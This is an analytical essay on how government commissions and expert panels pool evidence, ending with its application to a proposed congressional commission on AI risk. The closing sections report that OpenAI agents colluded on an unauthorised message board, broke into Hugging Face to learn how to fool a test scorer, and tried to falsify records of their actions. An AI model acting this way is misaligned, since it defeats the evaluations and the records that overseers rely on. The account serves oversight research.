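The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, nearly three years after the attacks. It found that the intelligence agencies had failed to detect the plot because they did not share information, and it proposed a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre. President George W. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the changes. According to Tama, strong public support overcame their resistance. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform Act later that year.

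Slade Gorton, a Republican former senator on the commission, recalled that he and others chose not to write minority opinions that would weaken the report. After the commission formally closed, its members raised private money and kept campaigning.

The proposal for a national intelligence director predated the commission. One reviewer traces it back at least to a government report of 1971, and Tama accepts that most commission recommendations come from somebody else. He thinks the commission made it possible to pass the proposal by giving it bipartisan backing. Congress then weakened it by denying the director much of the intended power over budgets and staff. The reform still counts as a success on Tama's measure, because the government only has to adopt a proposal in part. Zegart argues that the commission's reforms have not accomplished much.

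In January 2001, the US Commission on National Security/21st Century warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. Journalists barely covered the report, and President Bush and his vice president declined a briefing. After the September 11 attacks eight months later, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's co-chairs to testify and introduced a bill based on its main proposal. The Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002 from 22 existing organisations with 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not have been created without the commission.

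The report did not change between January and September, but far more people wanted to read it after the attack. A government's first reaction is therefore a poor guide to whether advice is sound. The attack proved that the warning was right, but not that merging 22 organisations was a good response.

### State task forces and public opinion

Tama studied only national security, where reforms rarely affect voters' incomes directly. *“Blue Ribbon” Commissions, Interest Groups, and the Formulation of Policy* (Ritchey and Nicholson-Crotty, 2015) examines a domestic question with a lot of money at stake, whether American states required health insurers to cover therapy for autism between 2001 and 2010. Some states first set up a task force to study the idea, so the researchers could follow the process from the creation of a task force to its recommendation and then to the law.

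Insurers wanted to prevent the task forces from forming. Ritchey reports in *State “Blue Ribbon” commissions can help small interest groups* (2015) that 20 per cent of the states where insurers gave most to candidates created a task force, compared with 50 per cent of the states where the industry was weakest. Once a task force existed, autism groups could put their case to it. In states with many such groups, 45 per cent of task forces recommended compulsory coverage. No task force did so in states with few autism groups, or in states where insurers gave generously to politicians.

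A task force's recommendation made a state 120 per cent more likely to pass the law. After accounting for the recommendation, the researchers found that neither insurers nor autism groups had any direct effect on whether the law passed. Lobbying by these groups had mattered earlier, when the task forces were deciding what to recommend.

These percentages come from small numbers, since there are only 50 states and not all had a task force. Legislators who already favoured the law may also have been more likely to create a sympathetic task force, in which case the 120 per cent overstates the recommendation's effect. But the study gives a reason to be careful with influential panels, because legislators seem to have relied on recommendations that partly reflected which lobby was stronger in their state.

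If commissions sway legislators, they might sway voters too. A 2021 article in The Conversation reports four survey experiments that tested this, with respondents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One experiment used a real policy of President Barack Obama's, which encouraged police departments to bring in independent investigators when officers killed a civilian.

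The researchers randomly divided respondents into four groups. One group read that the policy came from the federal government and another that it came from Obama. A third read that Obama had acted on the recommendation of an expert task force, and the fourth also read about the expertise of the task force's co-chairs. Respondents who learned of the task force approved of Obama's handling of the issue no more than those who read that he had acted alone. They also had about the same confidence in independent investigators. The other three experiments had similar results.

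This is good evidence that mentioning a commission does little for a president's policy, at least for Obama, the only president tested. It doesn't rule out Tama's account of public pressure in 2004. Reading one paragraph differs greatly from following a commission for months, and the 9/11 commissioners were arguing against a president's position, not endorsing it. A commission may also help politicians agree with each other even if voters take no notice.

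### What happens to British recommendations

British public inquiries usually do a lot of original research. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) examined ten inquiries and found that, where figures were available, they had heard an average of 200 witnesses and considered more than 52,000 documents. If governments don't act on their recommendations, a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the main reason.

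Eight of the ten inquiries made recommendations, 620 in all. The auditors estimated that the government accepted 45 per cent and accepted another 33 per cent in part or with conditions. It explicitly rejected only 7 per cent and gave no clear answer to the remaining 15 per cent. One inquiry, into poor care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire, made 290 of the recommendations, so the percentages depend heavily on how ministers responded to it.

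Accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out, which probably explains part of the gap between these figures and the one-fifth that Norris cites. But the two counts cover different sets of inquiries, so the difference between them does not measure the share of broken promises. Parliament's health committee had an expert panel examine promises ministers made after the inquiries into Mid Staffordshire and into maternity care at Morecambe Bay. The Independent reported that nine or more years after the government accepted the recommendations, the panel was still concerned about delays and rated overall progress as requiring improvement.

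Even a careful observer often cannot find out whether a government acted on a commission's recommendations. *Public inquiries* (Williams, 2026) describes the inquiry into abuse at Brook House, an immigration detention centre. A year after the inquiry ended, its chair said that the government had carried out one of her 33 recommendations. The BBC could not establish whether ministers had accepted another 23, and there was no information about five more. One out of 33 is therefore a minimum.

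No law obliges the government to respond to an inquiry (Ireton 2025, *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*), and the auditors found that no organisation was responsible for tracking the results. Parliamentary committees could do this but rarely have, and they fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries between 1990 and 2017 (Institute for Government, *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations*). Lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry, into events at a Chester hospital, had to compile their own table to find out what had become of earlier recommendations (Thirlwall Inquiry, *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined*). The government now keeps a public record of recommendations made since 2024, starting with the inquiries into infected blood and the Grenfell Tower fire.

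Some recommendations are hard to carry out because they don't require anyone to do anything in particular. An article in The Political Quarterly calls exhortations "sermons", which often have no incentive or penalty behind them. It classes as sermons 89 per cent of the recommendations from an inquiry into Ely Hospital, 66 per cent from one into the Bristol Royal Infirmary and 63 per cent from one into Mid Staffordshire.

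Ireton, drawing on the experience of people who have run inquiries, also advises them to make fewer recommendations. Tama found no clear evidence in his American data that a shorter list helps. He suggests that a commission can make many proposals as long as it draws attention to a few, because journalists and legislators seldom discuss more than a handful.

### Commissions as political cover

Many observers think governments appoint commissions mainly to look busy, delay a decision or avoid blame. President Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs that he had created commissions chiefly to keep troublesome people occupied. Kenneth Kitts, who studied five national security commissions, found that they can help a president deflect criticism and stay in control of policy. In Britain, the wish to avoid blame in the short term strongly influences whether ministers appoint an inquiry after a crisis,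 as do media attention and the government's popularity. Appointing an inquiry almost always causes delay, because completed British inquiries launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, according to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*.

The evidence for these motives is strong, but a commission that a government created for political cover can still change policy. In 2004, after inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge. He wanted to defuse the issue before an election, and the commission's mandate excluded how his White House had used the intelligence. A New York Times editorial said the commission's report was not worth publishing.

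But Bush told agency heads to report on how they would implement each of the commission's 74 proposals. He approved a new national security branch within the FBI over its director's objections. FBI and Justice Department officials told Tama that the reorganisations would not have happened without the report.

The sceptics were right about why Bush created the commission, but contrary to their predictions, it changed the agencies within its mandate. It did not examine the White House, which was outside that mandate. Anyone judging a new panel should therefore check what its mandate omits.

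Governments can't always control the panels they appoint, but they can ignore their findings. President Lyndon Johnson's commission on the 1967 riots blamed white institutions for the ghetto and embarrassed him by implying that his social programmes were not working. Its report sold more than two million copies but, in Tama's judgement, produced no significant policy change.

### Why adoption is poor evidence of correctness

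A government chooses the question and usually at least some of the members, then decides which recommendations to accept. At each step it can favour what it already wanted. *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, a later article by Tama, argues that presidents can use commissions to gain power over agencies, because the reforms they propose often centralise decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also selective about Kemeny's recommendations and resisted those that threatened its own leaders. In both cases, adoption is better evidence of who benefited from a recommendation than of its merits.

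Rejection also does not show that advice was bad. Ministers may turn down a sound proposal because it costs too much, and Ireton notes that a recommendation can become impossible to carry out after the government has accepted it. California's SB 53 enacted some of a state expert panel's advice on AI, which shows that legislators found that advice acceptable, but not that the law will prevent accidents.

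We can judge whether advice was right only by what happened later, and even that can be ambiguous. The House of Lords found that the Mid Staffordshire scandal might not have happened if the government had implemented the Bristol inquiry's recommendations. The Political Quarterly's article considers another possibility, that exhortations like Bristol's don't work. Without good records of what hospitals did between the inquiry and the scandal, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

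### Baird's proposal for an AI commission

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (October 2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, urged Congress to create a bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months to produce an initial report. Baird argues that the people building AI are themselves warning of catastrophe and that Congress is unprepared. The commission would include the leaders of congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest representatives and independent experts.

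The commission would answer four questions: what the federal government's role should be, what duties developers and deployers should have and how to enforce them, how companies and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird wants Congress to require safety reviews by the government and independent reviewers inside the companies right away, without waiting for the commission's report.

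Tama's findings suggest that this commission would struggle, because Congress would create it and its mandate would range from corporate duties to agreements with China. There is probably also no crisis in his sense, which requires a disaster or a government scandal. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might qualify, but Baird relies mainly on warnings about what could happen, and the Commission on National Security/21st Century also had a warning.

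Appointing sitting legislators could make it harder for a commission to agree. The federal budget commission that split 11–7 in 2010 had 12 sitting members of Congress. Tama thinks the split was predictable because serving legislators face constant partisan pressure, and he recommends appointing respected former members instead. A commission does need champions in Congress, and committee leaders are well placed to pass a bill, as Baird could answer. But those champions don't have to be commission members, since Lieberman championed the homeland security proposal without having sat on the commission that made it.

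Her precedents don't support the six-month timetable very well. She presents the end of the Cold War as a time when a commission built consensus quickly, but the Aspin–Brown Commission began work more than five years after the Berlin Wall fell. Its impact score was below the median, and Harold Brown, who led it, admitted to Tama that its members had not pushed hard for their proposals. The 9/11 Commission took about 18 months.

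The only body she mentions that produced a plan in six months was a private task force on sharing intelligence, convened by a foundation she used to run. She says agencies began to use its ideas and the 9/11 Commission later incorporated them. This suggests that a small private group can quickly develop ideas for government to use, but it is weaker evidence that a commission full of committee leaders could do the same.

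Kemeny's commission finished in six months, but it investigated a single accident and could compel evidence. Baird describes her commission as a place to explore different points of view, and she does not propose letting it compel evidence from developers. Her schedule is also tight, because she wants a new Congress to be ready to legislate by spring, and a six-month report would have arrived in late April even if Congress had created the commission on the day her article appeared.

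Congress could improve the odds by asking only her second question, about the duties of developers and how to enforce them, and by appointing former legislators. Even then, it might ignore the report at first. The strongest argument for starting now is the example of the Commission on National Security/21st Century, whose proposal was ready when Congress suddenly wanted one. But after a disaster Congress may adopt whatever plan is available, with little time to check it, so the commission would have to get the details right beforehand.

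## How much can a panel learn by pooling what is already known?

A commission that can't gather its own evidence must get the details of a standard right using what its members know and what other people have published. A group can still end up knowing more than any of its members did. Hastie (2016) distinguishes two ways this happens. Averaging people's separate estimates partly cancels their different mistakes, and discussion can bring together facts that were scattered among them.

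Voting and talking can lead to opposite answers. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person knows more incriminating facts than exonerating ones, so all three vote guilty. If they share everything they know, they find three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

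### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group's vote is more reliable than the judgment of one member. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and members make mistakes independently of one another, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

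If a panel has three members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and exactly two in another 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. With nine such members the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, and with 41 more than 99 per cent. When members are usually wrong, the majority is right less often than each member is. If nine people are each right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 27 per cent of the time.

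Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's assumptions are almost never all true at once. Members who have never met can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in security camera footage, most jurors will convict, and adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. Jurors who are right in most cases can still usually be wrong when the evidence is misleading in this way.

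A version of Condorcet's jury theorem with weaker assumptions allows people to do worse than chance on a particular problem, as long as they tend to do better than chance across many. Larger groups are then still more reliable on average, but their reliability levels off below certainty. The theorem also needs a correct answer to exist, so a panel can't use it to decide how much risk the public should accept.

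### What shared sources do to a panel

A similar limit applies when panel members estimate a number, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard stops. Call the typical squared size of one member's error σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. A ρ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they make identical errors. The average of n estimates then has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent members it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the panel is worth:

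m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Nine members count as | Forty members count as | Upper limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 40 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, expanding a panel from nine members to forty adds less than a fifth of an independent opinion. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent opinions, where ρ is that correlation. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who give probabilities. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains that adding members helps little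 because it reduces the errors peculiar to each member but not the error they share.

The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and the panel takes a simple average. Real panels are less uniform, since two researchers from one laboratory probably share more errors with each other than with a lawyer. The formula also assumes that errors don't lean in one direction on average. If everybody tends to guess 20 points too low, the average will be about 20 points too low however many people contribute. Because the formula applies to averages rather than votes, the figure of 1.8 members should not be used in Condorcet's theorem.

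A panel can estimate how correlated its experts are only from questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, studied 28 expert panels run by the Delft University of Technology, most of which had answered enough such questions to test. They could reject independence among the experts in about half the cases, which they considered weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. However, the panels that passed as independent had mostly answered fewer test questions, so their tests may have been too short to detect dependence.

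One of the panels had eight experts, who estimated how material released into the air disperses. Their average correlation was about 0.55, which by the formula makes them worth about 1.7 independent experts. This figure is rough because Kallen and Cooke recorded only whether each estimate was too high or too low, not by how much. But in their raw data, all eight experts guessed too low on eight of 23 questions. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened on fewer than one.

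Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks when panel members relied on the same sources. If every member of an AI panel learned about a model from its developer's safety report, a flaw in the company's testing affects all of their judgments. Thirty more readers might catch a mistake in the report's reasoning, but they could not find a test result the company had left out.

### What happens when members talk

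Discussion could help if members told each other what only they knew. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study whether people do this. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a version in which candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good and six bad. All three judges know A's bad points and B's good ones, but the experimenter divides A's good points and B's bad ones among them. Each judge's information therefore favors B, and the group can discover that A is better only by pooling what its members know.

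*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, in which groups of students chose a student president. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, groups whose members all had the full information chose the best candidate 83 per cent of the time. A later meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues combined the results of 65 such studies. It found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when each member had only part of the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

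Part of the reason is probability. If each of nine people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 96 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact only one of them knows.

Better motivation doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid people for finding the best candidate and told them how much each characteristic was worth. Their groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Sharing every fact isn't enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information and then a record of a discussion that included all of it. They still hardly ever found the right answer. The paper's explanation is that people judge new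 information by whether it fits the preference they already have.

These experiments are somewhat unfair to real panels. The researchers arranged the facts so that everyone's first impression would be wrong, and participants had far less time than a commission has. But a panel could easily face the same problem of misleading first impressions, for instance if one engineer on it knows that a popular safeguard fails in practice. A few people also knew of the warning that might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, but it got lost when two departments discussed it.

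A chair can help panel members share more of what they know. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that groups which shared more information performed better. Members shared more when the discussion had a set structure and when they cooperated. They shared less when they differed from one another, which is a problem for a panel that recruits diverse members in order to hear different things.

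Another difficulty is that panel members may copy people who speak early or with authority. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each member either follows an opinion leader or judges independently. If members who judge independently are right 70 per cent of the time, and each member has more than about a 29 per cent chance of following the leader, a large group will usually be wrong whenever the leader is wrong. The first person to speak in a meeting can become such a leader without meaning to.

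In experiments, people who see each other's estimates start to agree. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites work by Lorenz and colleagues showing that this made people's predictions more correlated and could make the group less accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people move towards the most common answers, so that a group can appear to agree on a value far from the truth. But influence doesn't always do harm. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depended on how far influence was concentrated in a few people and on how the group's first estimates were distributed.

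Discussion can also make a group's initial view more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. If most of the arguments members know favour one side, most of those they hear will favour it too. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch note that discussion often strengthens people's earlier preferences instead of bringing out new information. A panel that starts fairly worried about AI, or fairly relaxed about it, may become much more certain without having learned anything.

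### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Structured elicitation collects and combines judgements using a set procedure meant to reduce these errors. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts separately and anonymously answer a questionnaire and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own. After two or more rounds, the facilitator usually reports the median.

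Delphi removes the advantage of speaking first, and its anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds, but the majority can still sway them. Experts who see that most others answered 40 per cent may move towards 40 because of a good argument or merely because they feel exposed, and the final agreement looks the same either way. A facilitator who circulates reasons along with the numbers at least gives experts a better basis than popularity for revising their answers.

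The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and privately write down their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best guess. They then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out evidence and clear up misunderstandings of the question. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these second estimates.

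IDEA seems the better fit for a panel that can meet, because members can exchange facts without having to reach a consensus. Their private first estimates also record what they thought before anyone influenced them. But neither procedure can correct a mistake in a source that everyone has read.

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Besides answering the questions of interest, the experts give ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores each expert on calibration (whether the true values fall inside the ranges as often as the expert said they would) and information (how narrow the ranges are). The product of the two scores determines how much weight the expert's answers get.

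Kallen and Cooke reported the results for the panel of eight experts on dispersion and for a panel of five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities. Higher scores are better.

| Whose answer | Dispersion panel | Office rent panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts weighted by performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Experts weighted equally | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Best single expert | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Performance weights beat equal weights by a factor of more than three in one case and more than eleven in the other. These large gains come from only two illustrative cases, in a paper co-written by the method's inventor. The analysts also set the weights and compared the results on the same test questions, which favours the weighted answer. The main dispute about the method is whether its advantage holds on new questions.

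In the office rent case, the weighted answer was the same as the best manager's, so the method had in effect discarded the other four answers. That may be good forecasting, but a government that had appointed five people to represent different interests would find it hard to explain why four of them had no influence.

Kallen and Cooke also tried a formula that corrects for the correlation between experts. On the dispersion panel, it produced very narrow ranges and a calibration score of 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights. Correcting shared errors afterwards is evidently much harder than finding people with different sources.

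### Choosing which studies to read

Most panels spend more time on published studies than on estimating numbers, and the choice of studies can determine the conclusion before the panel deliberates. In a narrative review, authors pick the studies themselves. Field notes in *Can Meta-Analysis Be Trusted?* that this was once the only way to assess a body of research. A systematic review follows search rules that its authors state in advance.

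Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's work on information sharing is an example. They searched three databases, followed citations in both directions and wrote to researchers who had presented relevant work at conferences. They received 80 per cent of the manuscripts they asked for, and half of those qualified. They left out studies that reported too little to calculate a correlation. Each then coded all 72 studies separately, and they initially agreed on 90 per cent of the results. A critic who thinks they left out the wrong studies can repeat the search with a different rule, whereas critics of a narrative review often can't tell which studies it left out.

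Research on the wisdom of crowds shows how much the choice of examples matters. *Improving Collective Estimations* recounts the usual opening anecdote, in which Francis Galton visited a farmers' fair and the median of 784 guesses at the weight of an ox was better than any single guess. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) instead analysed the whole US Survey of Professional Forecasters, without picking out successes. It concluded that the forecasts did not scatter evenly around the truth and that the crowd's record hardly justified the fuss about its wisdom. It suggests that people remember the anecdotes in which the crowd did well.

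Selection can also happen before a panel starts reading. Suppose 20 teams test a useless safeguard and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. On average, one team will wrongly find that the safeguard works. If only that team publishes, even a perfectly careful search will find only its mistaken study. Good reviewers therefore ask for unpublished work, but a panel's request does not oblige an AI developer to share its failed tests.

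In two months, a panel could do a small systematic review of a single question, such as how often outside testers defeat a particular kind of safeguard, but not a full review of AI safety. It could publish its search terms and a list of what it excluded. It would have to settle on the question early. Commissions tend to redefine their problem as they work, according to Social Science Space, and a search designed for the original question may miss evidence that matters for the new one.

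### How expert forecasts of AI have scored

AI is a good test of pooled judgement because experts have made many numerical forecasts about it, and some can now be checked. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023 that included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition maths problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, but that the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

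The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and exchanging written reasons to try to improve one another's forecasts. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

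| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters weren't gloomy about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit simple rules.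 A panel should still have to explain why its forecast departs from the trend.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model reached 40.7. Their forecasts were slightly too high on a software test and 20 points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill.

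The respondents were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They put only a 30 per cent chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. A panel writing safety rules would have cared more about the risk rating than about FrontierMath.

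The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked about METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

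Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored these and other forecasts, including his own as a member of the panel. In 2025 he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's, and they reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

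The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

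Even with more than a thousand researchers, the forecast was off by about 28 years because their errors were mostly in the same direction, and taking the median can't correct that. A panel's errors may not cancel even when its members openly disagree. Murphy and colleagues found wide differences between their experts, but most of the group still forecast too low on the benchmarks that Todd scored.

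Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress, and actual progress was slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, first estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 per cent. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. They have an interest in sounding optimistic, but a panel that ignored them for that reason would have done worse on these questions.

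A narrative reviewer could use this record to support almost any verdict. The 2025 survey suggests that forecasters predict benchmarks well, the 2022 tournament suggests that they are much too cautious, and the grading of *AI 2027* suggests that they overestimate progress. The samples explain much of the difference. The 421 people in the 2025 survey came mostly through a newsletter and social media, half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

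The wording of questions can mislead readers too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a headline about a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress after critics objected in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. They said the question had asked panellists to predict other panellists' judgements, which is different from asking how likely rapid progress is.

A panel probably can't settle disagreements about long-term danger by trusting the people with the best short-term records, although Cooke's method does something similar with test questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about catastrophic risks by 2100.

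A panel can now get ordinary forecasts cheaply from AI. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the competition tests predictions of what will happen, and a panel recommending a standard needs to know what would happen if developers had to follow it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

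Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show that a standard works. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that states which require audits of AI developers will have fewer accidents. Those states may also have more cautious developers, in which case the audits might not prevent any accidents.

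## Which questions about frontier AI need evidence that panels do not have?

There are many questions a panel can't settle by reading more papers or finding better ways to combine its members' opinions, such as whether audits prevent accidents. But anyone can look up the answers to many other questions about AI rules. If a panel sorts its questions by the evidence they need, it can see which recommendations it can support.

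Public evidence is most useful for designing institutions. For example, a panel that wants AI developers to report incidents can study American aviation's confidential reporting system and recommend something similar, without access to any developer's internal information. Since the 1970s, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which can't punish anyone and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

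A panel can't learn from published papers whether a new model is able to break into a well-defended network, or how often a new safeguard fails. Someone has to test the model and the safeguard. Outsiders can test a product once it is on sale, but only with its safeguards on. They need the developer's cooperation to test a model without its safeguards or before its release.

Even unlimited testing of a model reveals little about the company that built it. An investigator needs access to the company's records or staff to learn how much AI is speeding up its research, or whether its engineers can raise concerns without losing money.

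| Question for a standard-setter | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who should receive incident reports, and should they be confidential? | Experience in aviation and other industries |
| Does any law give a regulator access to models? | Statutes |
| Can a model break into a hardened network without human help? | Tests with the model's safeguards off |
| How often does a safeguard fail? | Repeated attacks on it by skilled testers |
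| Why did an AI agent disobey its instructions? | Full records of what it did and how it reasoned |
| Is AI speeding up a developer's own research? | Internal test scores, computing records, interviews |
| Can employees safely report dangers? | Interviews and employment contracts |

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said they did it to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. A panel could have read that explanation the same week, but it took an investigation to find out whether it was complete.

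Two employees of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their findings in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning about what to do next (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI also arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment.

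The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the agents' reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, but many mistakenly expected the scorer to fail them if they had obviously cheated, so they thought having the answer wouldn't be enough. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, though they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

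If the agents had only tried to get the answers, developers could mostly solve the problem by guarding the answers better. But agents that tamper with scores and records threaten the evidence that later inspectors would rely on. METR drew this lesson in October, arguing that developers should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security, according to the publication list in its *Updates*. A panel that had read only the first reports would have had much less reason to recommend this.

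OpenAI removed little that mattered from what METR and Redwood wrote, but it had agreed the investigation's narrow limits with them beforehand. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone or whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. A standard-setter would want to know these things at least as much as the agents' motives.

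### How fast research is accelerating at Anthropic

If AI systems speed up AI development, dangerous abilities could arrive before regulators can test for them. Public evidence about whether this is happening can mislead. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is visible when the models that Anthropic keeps for its own use are included.

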